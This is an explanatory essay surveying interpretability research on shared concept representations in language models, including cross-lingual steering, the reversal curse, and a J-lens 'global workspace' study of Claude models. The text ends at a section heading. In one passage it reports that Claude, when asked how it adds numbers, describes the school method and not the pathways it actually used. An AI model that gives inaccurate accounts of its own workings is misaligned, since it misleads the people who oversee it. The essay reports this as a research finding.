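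### Why an open channel is not a workspace

Some networks are designed with a shared workspace. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal et al., 2021) describes a network in which separate modules compete to write to a shared, limited-capacity store. Suppose there are ten modules and the store holds two vectors. At each step, the two modules with the highest scores write to the store, and all ten read it. The other eight modules' results stay in those modules, and a new vector can enter the store only by replacing an old one.

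Unlike the built-in workspace, the residual stream does not limit what can enter. At every layer, each attention head and MLP adds its output, and nothing has to be removed first. When the stream gets crowded, directions overlap and readings become less accurate. Reading is also less uniform than in the built-in workspace, because a later component may have no weights in the direction where an earlier one wrote.

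Tokens compete for attention within each head, since the head's weights add up to 1 and more weight on "Rome" means less on "Paris". But each head computes its own weights at each position, so one head can put most of its weight on "Rome" while another puts most on "Paris". Both add their results to the stream, so attention doesn't select a single winner to broadcast.

As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges, transformers also have no obviously separable input processors like the specialists that compete in workspace theory, and any broadcast has to happen within a single pass through the layers. The architecture still allows training to produce selection inside the residual stream, but does not require it. Selection could arise if many later components came to read the same few directions and only some contents were written there.

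Even a built-in bottleneck wouldn't guarantee a common code. If one module encoded "plural" as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), all ten modules could receive both vectors, but a module that had learned only the first encoding wouldn't detect "plural" in the second.

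## Whether one concept has one representation across languages, modalities and tasks

"Small", "petit" and "小" mean the same thing, but a language model starts with a different vector for each. If the model has a shared representation of the concept, all three words should produce the same direction in the middle layers, and later layers should be able to use that direction in French and Chinese as they do in English. The same question applies to a picture and its caption, or to a sum written in digits and in words.

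### A detour through English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. Each Chinese answer was a single token with a single-token English equivalent, so the logit lens could show the probability of both words at every layer.

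The largest model has 80 layers. In the first 40, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, it favoured the English word, although the task was to translate French into Chinese. It favoured the Chinese word only in the last ten layers.

This result could come from a model that translates into English, works out the answer and then translates it into Chinese, but it could also come from a model that never uses English internally. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for the concept of a flower and the second for the language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. Suppose also that the output direction for "flower" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "花" is (0.6, −0.8). The vector (1, 0) contains the concept but no language, yet the lens gives "flower" a score of 0.8 and "花" only 0.6. If a late layer adds (0, −1),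 the scores become 0.2 and 1.4, and the model outputs "花".

Wendler and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They think the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. As evidence, they found that the middle-layer vectors pointed mostly away from the output directions of all words, in any language. The logit lens does not detect the part of a vector that points away from those directions.

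The amount of English found in a model's activations also depends on the method used to measure it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activation vectors, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens showed a lot of English. The tuned lens mostly showed the languages of the task, but it tends to skip intermediate steps, so it could have missed a detour through English. The third method represents each language as a cloud of vectors and estimates which cloud a new vector most likely belongs to. It also showed less English than the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody knows the model's true "internal language", if there is one.

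A shared representation can lean towards one language, as Llama-2's seems to, without being that language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found that when Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, processed English text, its middle-layer vectors were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mix of languages. The tokens closest to its middle-layer vectors were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but a sentence and its translation still had similar vectors. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that, in models retrained on different mixtures of text, shared representations form even without a dominant language such as English.

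### Sharing the meaning while keeping the language

Wu and colleagues propose that language models learn a space in which inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their form. This semantic hub hypothesis is named after a region of the human brain that is thought to combine what we know about a thing from sight, sound and language. The researchers measured the similarity between the last-token vectors of 5,260 English sentences and those of their Chinese translations, then subtracted the average similarity for pairs that were not translations. Translated pairs were more similar than this baseline, especially in the middle layers.

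*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) seems to contradict this. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. At the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that language outweighs content at every layer.

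Both results can be true of the same vectors. Suppose each sentence vector has a part of length 3 for its meaning and a part of length 1 for its language, and the language parts for Spanish and French point in opposite directions. A Spanish sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its French translation and 0.1 with an unrelated Spanish sentence, so meaning outweighs language. But averaging thousands of sentences in one language cancels out the meanings and leaves only the language part, so every Spanish sentence is closest to the Spanish average, however small the language part is. The result with averages shows that the model keeps track of the language throughout, which it has to do to answer in the right one, but it doesn't show that language outweighs meaning.

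Wu and colleagues' test is also fairly weak, because a translation passes even if it is only slightly closer to the original than an unrelated sentence is. We learn more by taking a direction found in one language and checking whether it works the same way in another.

### Using an English direction in Chinese

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, did this for negation, which languages express differently. English puts "not" after a verb like "is", while French puts "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb. They took 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight", and averaged the difference between the vectors in each pair. While a model translated a new sentence, they added this average difference to the source sentence's vectors to insert a negation, or subtracted it to remove one.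 They counted a trial as a success only if the translation was in the right language, made sense and kept the rest of the content.

The experiments covered six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the language of the source sentence, the direction derived from English inserted a negation in 48% to 100% of trials and removed one in 77% to 99%. Random directions typically succeeded in none. The direction also affected negations expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word like "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them.

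However, Nguyen and colleagues had to add two to six times the natural difference between the sentences, and such a large change might work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Still, they didn't fit a translation between the languages, and a direction that represented negation only in English would not be expected to work in Chinese.

Wu and colleagues found a similar effect for sentiment. They subtracted Llama-3's vector for "Bad" from its vector for "Good" and added the result while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This made the continuations more positive, about as effectively as using a vector made from Spanish or Chinese words.

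To see how shared and language-specific parts of a model work together, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to break the model's computation into features. One group of features represented "small", another the task of finding an opposite, and a third the language. Of the 27 features in the groups that looked multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

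They could replace each group separately:

| Replacement | Effect in each language |
|---|---|
| "Find an opposite" with "find a synonym" | A synonym of "small", in the same language |
| "Small" with "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the same language |
| One language's features with another's | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts and worked in all three languages. But the synonym features again had to be about four times their usual strength to change the answer, so they may be only part of the mechanism. Other methods give similar results. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a test that copies the vectors for one concept, such as "mill", into a prompt that asks for a different word in French. If the model then gives the French for "mill", the vectors must have carried the concept without fixing the output language.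 The study of a workspace in Claude models also reports that swapping English directions changed an answer in Chinese.

To measure how often languages share features, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese. They divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. For example, if each version activates 100 features and 50 of them are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or one third. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the difference was largest in the middle layers and smallest near the input and output. Anthropic says that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

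The shared features for "say large", however, connect more strongly to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call English the default output of a multilingual representation.

The shared code also depends on which languages a model has learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. It aligns each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then checks where 1,000 other English concepts fall on contrasts such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for example, might fall in a different place if the second language comes from a culture where brides wear red. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the concepts more than two English-only models usually differ, and the direction could depend on the language.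 We would expect this if the languages share a code, because with separate codes, learning Chinese would be less likely to change how the model represents "wedding dress" in English.

### Pictures and captions

A vision-language model such as LLaVA turns an image into a series of vectors and passes them through the same layers as text. Wu and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, images were closer to their own captions than to other captions. When they showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images, the word closest to a patch's vector was the right colour up to about 20% of the time. That is far above chance with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but most patches were closest to some other word.

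Wu and colleagues also intervened on pictures in a different model, Chameleon. They showed it two colours, replaced the vectors for one of them with the output direction for a third colour's word, and asked which colours were in the picture. The other colour served as a control, since simply pushing the model to name the third colour could have changed its answer about both. They report that the intervention reliably changed the answer as intended, although they tried only 48 combinations of very simple images.

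Experiments with sums and computer code gave similar results. When a Llama model was about to complete "4=1+", Wu and colleagues used directions from English number words to shift its vector from "three" towards "two". In up to about 90% of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then added the difference, as in "4=1+2+1", so it evidently used the changed number in the rest of the calculation.

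In some models that compare images with text, the representations of the two don't match closely. CLIP has separate networks for images and captions, and learns to score a picture higher with its own caption than with others. In 2022, Liang and colleagues described a "modality gap" in models of this type, with images in one region of the supposedly shared space and captions in another.

A small example shows how CLIP can work despite the gap. Let the first number in each vector stand for dogs, the second for cats, and the third for whether the input is a picture or a caption:

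| | Caption "dog" (1, 0, −1) | Caption "cat" (0, 1, −1) | Picture of a cat (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The dog picture has a higher dot product with its own caption than with the wrong one, so matching pictures to captions works. But its dot product with a picture of a cat is higher still. Here we could close the gap by dropping the third number, just as we could remove the language part from the Spanish and French sentences. If pictures and captions in real models differed only by a constant offset like this, the gap would be a mild failure of the common code. The failure would be more serious if the directions for dogs and cats also differed between pictures and captions.

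### Do different networks converge?

A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on images may still represent the same pairs of things as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks become more alike in this way as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data, because the data all come from the same world.

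Their main measure uses nearest neighbours. Suppose we have 1,000 captioned pictures. We give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each captioned picture, we then list the ten others whose vectors are closest to it in each model. If the two lists for a picture of a dog share two items, its score is 0.2, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Other studies use measures such as CKA that compare all the distances at once.

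*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons these scores can be too high. First, if two networks give inputs random vectors with far more dimensions than there are inputs, nearly all the vectors within each network will be almost at right angles to each other. CKA will then find an almost perfect match between unrelated representations. Second, the score may come from the best-matching pair of layers. Comparing every layer of a 30-layer network with every layer of a 40-layer one gives 1,200 scores, and the highest will usually be well above average even if they are all due to chance.

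We can correct for both by pairing the pictures with the wrong captions and repeating the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. This shows how high the scores go by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) rescales the real scores so that the chance level becomes zero and a perfect match stays at one. If shuffled pairs reach 0.6, for example, a real score of 0.7 becomes 0.25.

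After such corrections, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found little evidence that the overall geometry converges, but it still found agreement about which items are near neighbours. For example, two networks might both place dogs close to wolves but differ in how far they place dogs from cars or cathedrals.

Even perfect convergence between two networks would not show that either uses a common code internally. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained transformers on English alone and on German alone, and found that parallel sentences had similar relations to one another in both models. A fitted rotation could also transfer factual content from one model to the other. The rotation was necessary because the models had learned similar structures in different coordinates. A single network could contain two such structures, one for each language, and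 the CKA between them would still be high. Directions found in one language that work in another without rotation are better evidence of a shared code within a network.

### Two routes to one sum

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

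The pathways represent different facts about the sum, rather than encoding the same content in two ways. Neither contains the whole number, so there is no single representation of 95 early in the calculation. When asked to explain its method, the model didn't mention the pathways and instead gave the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

However, the individual steps are surprisingly general, and the model reuses them in text that contains no visible sum. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, so adding 6 and 9 gives the last digit of the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and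 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

In a different prompt, the model had to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the object they spelled. The model worked out the letters separately, and no feature for the whole word appeared before it wrote "BOMB". The initials and the word therefore didn't share a representation, even though the model could produce the word from the initials.

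### Fractured representations

A network may be able to produce the right outputs without representing anything in a unified way. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training often has this result, which they call a fractured entangled representation. Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Every unit has a value at every pixel, so we can draw its activity as a picture and see what it contributes.

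Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to reproduce a Picbreeder image using gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a butterfly image that the trained network reproduced almost exactly. The units in the Picbreeder network showed patterns that followed the butterfly's symmetry, but those in the trained network showed irregular patterns that did not.

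Two networks can draw exactly the same butterfly even if one calculates each pixel's distance from its middle and uses that to draw both wings, while the other learns each wing separately. Changing one weight in the first network might make both wings longer, while in the second it might distort a patch of one wing. Kumar and colleagues saw this kind of difference when they varied the weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that the more orderly networks also forget less of their earlier training when they learn something new.

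The butterfly shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee a common code, but it is less informative about how often large models lack one. A network that draws only one butterfly gains nothing from representing wings in a reusable way, whereas a language model processes negation in millions of sentences and can save a lot of capacity by representing it once. Picbreeder also differs from ordinary training both in how weights change and in what is rewarded, since its users rewarded many different images along the way. If language models' representations were badly fractured, it would be hard to explain why an English negation direction works so well in Vietnamese.

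### Facts that work in only one direction

A model trained on the sentence "Mira Holt is the author of *The Glass Harbour*" may learn to complete "Mira Holt is the author of" but be unable to say who wrote *The Glass Harbour*. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse and demonstrated it by training models on invented facts. They also found that GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the mother only 33% of the time. The GPT-4 result is less clear-cut, because far more text has been written about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

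Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model doesn't represent a concept consistently. It may have one representation of Mira Holt when it reads her name and another when it has to predict her name, so what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. They think different concepts also get entangled. Models they designed to represent concepts more consistently largely overcame the reversal curse. But they had to give these models the positions of the concepts in the input, and they concede that their solutions are tailored to the task.

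An inconsistent code may be only part of the explanation. A phone book uses the same names and numbers whichever way we search it, but finding a number from a name is much easier than finding a name from a number. A network could likewise have one representation of Mira Holt and one of her book, but have learned only the link from her to the book. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. If a model learns only to predict what comes next, the sentence about Mira Holt trains it to get from the author to the book, but not from the book to the author.

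Models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, by following a pointer from "Rome" back to "Bob". The curse therefore concerns facts stored in the weights more than the activation vectors the model builds while reading.

We can't infer from GPT-4's results how often the models of late 2026 fail. A correct answer from a newer model also wouldn't prove that it stores the fact in a form that works both ways. Its training data might have included the fact in both orders, or it might generate the names of several authors and check what each one wrote. A better test would use invented facts that appear in training in only one order, and require an immediate answer.

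### Where the common code holds

The evidence for a shared representation is strongest for familiar concepts and for general properties such as negation and sentiment, in the middle layers of models that have learned several languages well. Directions found in one language change the output in another as expected, without a fitted mapping between the languages. There is also good evidence, mainly from one model, that very different tasks share some steps of arithmetic. For images, the evidence covers simple properties such as colour, in models that process pictures and text in the same layers. Researchers would need similar interventions on more complex scenes to show that the shared representation extends much further.

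Stored facts are the clearest exception, since a model trained on a fact linking A and B can produce B when given A but fail to produce A when given B. We also shouldn't expect a common code near the input and output, where processing depends on the particular words and language. Most of the successful interventions used common words, short sentences and widely spoken languages, so a model could pass these tests and still have separate codes for rarer concepts or for languages it handles poorly.

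## Evidence for a workspace in language models

A direction for negation found in English also works in Chinese, so different inputs can lead to the same representation. A workspace also requires the network to make a few selected contents available to many processes, while most of its work goes on without them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present evidence of such a selection inside Claude models. Because people can usually put conscious contents into words, they looked for representations that a model could put into words. They then tested whether the same representations do the other jobs of a workspace, such as carrying the intermediate steps of a calculation. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

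### What a model could say

Suppose we slightly change one number in the residual stream at a middle layer and let the rest of the model run. The final residual stream then changes a little too, both at that token position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with a column for every number we could alter and a row for every number that could respond. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this table:

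$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here *t* is the position where we make the change at layer ℓ, and *t*′ is the same or a later position, where we measure the effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

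Next, we multiply *J*_ℓ by the unembedding matrix *W*_U, which contains the output direction of every token in the vocabulary. This gives one J-lens vector per token. Apart from a rescaling step, we read an activation by taking its dot product with each vector and listing the tokens with the highest scores.

The earlier example of "plural" shows what the matrix does. Suppose later layers clear the first number and add its value to the second, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (0, *a* + *b*), and the output direction for "plural" is (0, 1). Then

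$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0,\,1)\,J = (1,\,1)$$

Suppose a vector from an early layer is (1, 0), where the first number stores "plural". Its dot product with the J-lens vector (1, 1) gives a score of 1. The logit lens uses the vector (0, 1) at every layer, so its score for the same early vector is 0.

In this example the Jacobian is the same for every input, but in a real model it depends on the text. In a prompt about how many legs an animal has, a small push along the direction for "spider" might raise the score of "eight" by 5 and that of "spider" by 1. In each of 99 prompts on other subjects, it might raise "spider" by 1 and not change "eight". The average effect is then 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight". Averaging therefore keeps a direction's general effect on the model's output and nearly removes effects specific to one context. Because the average includes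 later positions, it also captures a direction's effect on a word ten tokens later, even when the model is about to output something else.

The J-lens predicted the model's next token less accurately than the tuned lens or the logit lens. But on prompts that required a known intermediate step, it revealed the step more reliably than either, and swaps along its directions changed the answer more often. It still did better than both when averaged over only ten texts.

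### The J-space and the swap

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones rather than a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin. If only one of the three directions at 120 degrees from the first section is allowed at a time, the J-space consists of three rays. The vectors (1, 0) and (−½, 0.866) each lie on a ray, but their sum, (½, 0.866), falls between two rays and so lies outside the J-space, whereas a linear subspace would contain it. With 25 vectors allowed at a time, the rays become cones with up to 25 dimensions, one for every possible choice of vectors. The J-space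 part of an activation is the nearest point in any of these cones, which an algorithm finds approximately. Subtracting that point from the activation gives the part outside the J-space.

To swap two concepts, we first measure how much of each is present by finding the mixture of their J-lens vectors that best matches the activation. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The best match is 2 of "spider" and 0 of "ant". The activation's dot product with "ant" is 1.2, but only because the two vectors overlap. Exchanging the amounts gives 0 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", so the activation becomes (1.2, 1.6, 5). The third number stays the same because both vectors are zero there. If neither concept is present, both amounts are close to zero and the swap changes almost nothing.

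### Report and control

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the model's activations, it answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the message. The model later reported a thought about lightning, without having written the word earlier in its response. Across 100 concepts, it reported the implanted one in most trials.

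They acknowledge that a result like this was to be expected. The lens finds directions that make words more likely, so adding the direction for "lightning" should make "lightning" more likely. They therefore also obtained concept vectors without the lens, by recording activations for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, which here means roughly its share of the vector's squared length.

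| What they swapped | How often the new concept reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

The last condition reset the relevant J-space amounts to their original values at every layer, so the remainder couldn't work indirectly by causing a later layer to write the new concept into the J-space.

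The method explains part of the gap between 59% and 5%. Removing the J-space part takes out the directions most closely tied to saying the word, so the remainder was likely to be bad at making the model say it. Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the squared length, which normally makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so rescaling made it nearly four times stronger, relative to the remainder, than it is in the model. But in the implanted-thought experiment, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, so its failure isn't just due to the rescaling. Most of the vector for lightning seems to do something other than help the model say "lightning". This doesn't mean the J-space part holds a small share of the information, because variance doesn't translate directly into information, as *J-Space*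 points out.

People can also bring something to mind deliberately. When Claude was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout. When it was instructed to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared, followed at higher layers by "seven". But in such tests, merely mentioning the topic had almost as much effect as an instruction to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the topic was no better at suppressing it than mentioning it, though calling the topic irrelevant did suppress it. Much of the apparent control could therefore come from simply reading the word.

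In a further test, researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-lens readout, while a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded. Across four tests like this, the instruction moved such probes by about one standard deviation or less, compared with three to six for text that really had the property. The instruction evidently affected the J-space more than these probes. But the probes were trained to recognise real examples, presumably from signs such as syntax, which imagining a different language doesn't change. Other representations outside the J-space might still respond to instructions.

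### Steps on the way to an answer

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal before it can give the number. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The lens is built so that the direction for "spider" only has to make the model more likely to say "spider", which doesn't guarantee that the direction will also determine the outcome of a calculation, as it did here.

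The J-space can also contain a word that the model plans to use later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping it for "light" throughout the text changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

On 50 prompts with one unstated step, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, so the model was using the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "ant" worked because it already contained some of the answer, "6".

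They also repeated the division into two parts for 90 prompts, representing each unstated concept by an average over texts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the variance of these averages. Swapping this part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

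The remainder can affect the answer, but it seems to do so mostly by changing the J-space at later layers. The figure of 6% may exaggerate this dependence, because the J-space was held at "spider" while the remainder of the activation changed to "ant". The low figure shows that the J-space usually prevails when the two conflict, but the remainder could still have its own influence when they agree.

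Arithmetic gives a more detailed picture. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers, in the order the calculation requires. Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 had these effects:

| Swap | Calculation that would follow | Most likely answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
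| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | 49, as before |

The same number, 63, leads to different answers depending on which step it replaces, so the later steps must operate on it. If the J-lens vector for 63 only pushed the model towards a particular answer, both swaps would have had the same effect. But the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space, since changing 4 or 17 in the J-space made essentially no difference. The J-space therefore contains some results of the calculation, but not all of the calculation happens there.

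The steps can also be in a different language from the answer. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered 大 ("big"), and the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese word. Swapping these English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 ("long"). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". The swap shows that a direction labelled with an English word can determine a Chinese answer. But that direction could represent a concept shared between the languages, like the concepts Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2.

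### One swap, many questions

If many processes can use a representation, changing it once should change the answers to many questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example with four questions about France. After the same replacement of the "France" representation with the "China" one, Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan.

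Gurnee and colleagues tested whether subtracting one concept and adding another would change a model's answer accordingly. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four different questions for each category. The expected answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the amounts subtracted and added. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, sometimes for months, rarely for animals and never for number words.

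Most of the failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so there was little to swap. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them inside it in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for their words. The swaps of 21 and 42 show that at least some numbers are represented in the J-space. But there is little evidence that the model uses the same representation of an animal or number word to answer many different questions.

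The successful country swap is good evidence that the processes that retrieve capitals, languages and currencies share a code for countries, but it doesn't show whether they all read one stored copy. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion, arguing that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. But the swap acted at every token position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed any number of copies that used the same direction.

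### Saying "French" while writing Spanish

In workspace theory, much of the brain's processing never reaches the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude. They gave it Spanish passages that never named the language, each followed by a question, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Request | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
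|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often for all the tasks, so there was something to swap in each task. This dissociation is the most convincing one, despite the small number of passages. The model uses the name of the language to answer questions about it, but can continue the passage without the name. One likely reason is that the swap did not change the passage,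 so the model could still identify the language from the Spanish words there.

Another experiment used line length. Gurnee's earlier work had shown that Claude tracks the number of characters in a line, which it needs to do to break lines at the right width. When the model just continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and it answered "46". When it was asked for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions and it answered "F". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line breaks.

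The model broke lines correctly with no numbers in the J-space. This is stronger evidence than the fact that the swap left the line breaks unchanged, because without numbers there the swap had almost nothing to exchange. Across eleven passages, the same count was available for routine use throughout, but it entered the J-space only when a question required it.

One experiment resembles Debner and Jacoby's, in which people could avoid a flashed word only if they were aware of it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they ablated the vector for "France" in the lower part of the J-space's range of layers, the model could still name France when asked for the country. But when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. Across 63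 such sentences, ablating another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Avoiding a word seems to depend on the J-space earlier in processing than saying the word does.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, across bands of layers of different widths. They spared the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply block its answer. The widest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

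| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Performance well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
| Much milder when the model wrote out its steps | School mathematics problems, answered directly or step by step |

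They conclude that the model can still parse and classify text but loses much of its ability to infer something abstract about the context and use it in writing. This fits the difference between the two mathematics tasks, since a model that writes down "42" doesn't have to hold it in the J-space.

Another possible explanation is that removing ten J-lens vectors damaged the production of words as well as reasoning, since these vectors are directions that make words more likely. In the tasks that survived, the model mostly chose an option, made a judgement or copied words from the text, whereas in those that suffered it had to find its own words. Sparing the most likely next tokens would not protect a word that the model planned to use later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. This would also explain why trivia questions suffered while multiple-choice questions did not, though both depend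 heavily on stored facts. The swaps of intermediate steps are better evidence about reasoning, because they redirected the model to a specific new answer. Anthropic's description of the ablated model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" therefore goes further than these tasks can support.

A milder version of the ablation also changed how models write about experience. When asked to describe its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but more flatly and mechanically. Removing other directions by the same amount had little effect. The models' descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter also became flatter, so the J-space seems to support the language of experience in general. The result doesn't show that Claude's descriptions of itself are accurate.

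### Training a model on what it would say

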